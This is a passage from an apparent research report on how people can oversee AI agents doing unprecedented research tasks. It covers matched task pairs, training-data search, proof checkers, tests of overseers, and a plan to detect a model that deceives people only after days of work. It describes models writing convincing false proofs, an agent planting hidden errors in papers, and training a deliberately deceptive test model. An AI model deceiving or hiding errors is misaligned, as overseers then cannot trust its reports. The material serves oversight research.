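Developers can also add the missing cases to the training data. This worked for large enough models in the experiments that inserted rare tasks into ordinary text. But developers have to foresee which kinds of tasks will matter and supply correct answers for the training examples. The benefit may also stay narrow, as with the murder mysteries, where generalization was shallow.

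Yan et al. and Mukhopadhyay et al. changed only the prompts, so their results don't show whether training on altered puzzles would teach a model to check details in general or only to handle similar puzzles.

More varied training data can help within one subject. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition math questions each and trained three small models on the questions. The small models averaged 32.8% on three math tests before training. Training on questions from plain requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. All three tests were in math, so the results do not show whether the benefit extends to other subjects.

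Rewarding unusual answers directly can reduce their quality. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for answers that were good, varied and different from its usual ones. On 100 open-ended prompts, one method raised the diversity score from 12.3 to 34.0 but lowered the quality score from 90.5 to 77.3. Increasing the number of training attempts per prompt from eight to 64 lowered quality further, to 69.1, and also reduced the number of distinct answers. They attribute this to a paradox in which rewarding a new answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the answer is no longer new.

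Their alternative leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short piece of advice for each prompt. When the prompt was to describe the first thing a time traveler notices, for example, the advice was to focus on one object that should not exist in that era. With this method, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers per prompt were good, distinct and unlike the usual ones, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model. When given the advice, four leading models that were not used in the training also produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality.

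This shows that a training remedy can carry over to other models, but it doesn't show that the remedy carries over to research. The test prompts were open-ended requests, many for creative writing, and a response counted as new if it differed from what the model usually wrote, even if it wasn't new to the world. An AI judge scored the quality, which is a weak standard for novel work.

Other evidence suggests the loss of variety is not inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and found that the same training method led to different levels of variety depending on the data. The loss was in the model's parameters rather than the format of its reasoning, so changing that format would not repair it. *PRISM*, a training method unrelated to the study of reviewers with the same name, is reported to preserve variety during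 reinforcement learning on math and code. Variety matters during this training because a model that keeps trying the same solution gets no feedback on any other.

### Writing matched pairs

An overseer who can't check the answer to a novel task can still check whether the detail that makes it novel affects the answer. This takes a pair of tasks that differ only in that detail. The people who wrote the pairs for RoR-Bench followed three rules that would also suit a pair written for a single task:

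- The altered version must need a different method, not just different numbers.
- It must have only one reasonable answer.
- Its wording must stay as close as possible to the original.

In the earlier example, an agent designs a test for deception that appears only after several days of work. The overseer can give this task to several copies of the agent, and give several other copies a version in which the deception appears within the first few messages. If both groups propose the same test, using short conversations, then the time before the deception appears has not affected the design.

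The second rule is hard to meet here, because a research task rarely has a single right design. But the comparison requires only a good reason to think that the two tasks call for different tests. Even if the designs differ, both may be bad. Someone also has to notice which detail matters before they can vary it.

### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, a search can reveal what a task or an answer resembles. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the steps:

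1. The tool splits the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes this fast, much as alphabetical order does in a dictionary.
3. It adjusts the ends of each match so that they don't cut a word in half.
4. It discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

In a paragraph about Celine Dion, for example, the tool finds the passage "Her career took off when she won the 1988" in the training data.

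Exact matching works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many documents.

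A search by meaning, like the one that found reworded test problems in Olmo 3's data, can detect the same method in different words. An overseer could search for the task before the work starts to see which familiar problems the model might confuse it with, then search for the model's answer afterwards. The overseer can do both without knowing the correct answer. If the agent's test for long-term deception closely resembles a published test that uses short conversations, the overseer knows to question whether short conversations can reveal long-term deception. But the test could still be valid despite a match, and it could be unoriginal even if the search finds nothing.

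These searches require the training text. Publishing only a model's parameters is not enough, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the full text from them. For a closed model, outsiders can search the web or an open corpus instead. A close match suggests that the model may have seen something similar, but finding no match is much less informative, because the company may also have used private documents or its own post-training examples. The company could run the search itself, or let an outside auditor submit searches without giving the auditor the text.

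### Checking the result

Some results can be checked without knowing how the model reached them. Bowkis and colleagues call proving a mathematical result a "crisp" task, one with clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. They also cite work in which models wrote convincing but false proofs. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a false proof however convincing it looks, and it doesn't need a reference answer to do so.

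However, a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement, and every definition it uses, means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The statement is then trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number (4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5). The checker will accept the proof, although the proof establishes nothing about primes. The pull could cause a similar mistake if a model translated an unusual claim into a more familiar theorem.

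A correctly written statement can also cover a narrower question than the one people care about, as with the outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A mathematician can see this by reading the statement, which takes far less work than following the proof.

Experiments can play a similar role for claims about the world. They need an observable outcome, but nobody has to know it in advance. They can also measure the wrong thing. For example, a surprising sycophancy method scored well on the benchmarks but did little in wider audits.

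### Testing the overseers

If nobody can safely check the result, people can at least measure how well the overseers judge similar work. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of task for this, both with answers the experimenters know.

One kind of test uses research that people completed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Weaker models with earlier cutoffs would make more completed studies available. The other kind uses tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't. Non-experts oversee the model's work with and without a proposed aid, and the experts' verdicts show how much the aid helped.

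Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments of this type:

- Agents receive the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project, and researchers compare how well agents and people continue it.
- Non-experts and agents tackle completed problems in teams with different structures and review methods.
- One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.
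- Agents predict groups of related events, which tests whether they allow for shared causes when they combine evidence.

Such tests could also evaluate scalable oversight methods, which help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two models argue about a claim, and a person needs to judge only the point that decides the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of these smaller judgments will still be difficult, and that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that share assumptions.

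These are proposals, not results, and both kinds of task are easier to judge than unprecedented work. A study completed after the cutoff may still use a method that was common before it, and experts can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. The tests are therefore better at exposing poor oversight than at proving that oversight is good. If reviewers often miss a badly chosen standard method in a completed study, there is little reason to trust them on a new one. But if they catch all of 20 planted errors, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence:

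1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even that limit applies only to errors like the planted ones.

### A plan for one unprecedented task

The following plan combines these methods, but the studies behind it did not test the combination. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to find out whether a new model starts to deceive people only after working on one project for several days.

1. Before reading any AI proposal, the overseer writes down the closest familiar task, which is testing for deception in short conversations. The overseer also notes how the new task differs and what would show that a proposed test has failed.
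2. The overseer asks the agent for a list of designs, explains the difference in the prompt, and collects ideas from people too. The agent's stated probabilities play no part in the choice.
3. Several fresh copies of the agent receive the task, and several others receive the version with early deception. The overseer questions any design that appears unchanged in both groups.
4. The overseer searches for the closest published tests, and searches the training data if they are available. For each assumption that a design shares with an earlier test, someone has to explain why it still holds.
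5. The team trains one small model to deceive people only after several days and another to stay honest. The people who run the proposed test don't know which is which. If the test can't tell the two apart, the team rejects it, however standard it is.
6. Reviewers receive the real report mixed with altered copies, including one that draws its conclusion from short conversations alone. If they miss that flaw, their approval of the real report counts for little.
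7. The final assessment treats agreement between copies of the agent as roughly one piece of evidence. It also states that the test has detected only the kind of deception that the team planted. If the new model could do serious harm by deceiving people in some other way, the company limits what the model can do until it has a test for that too.
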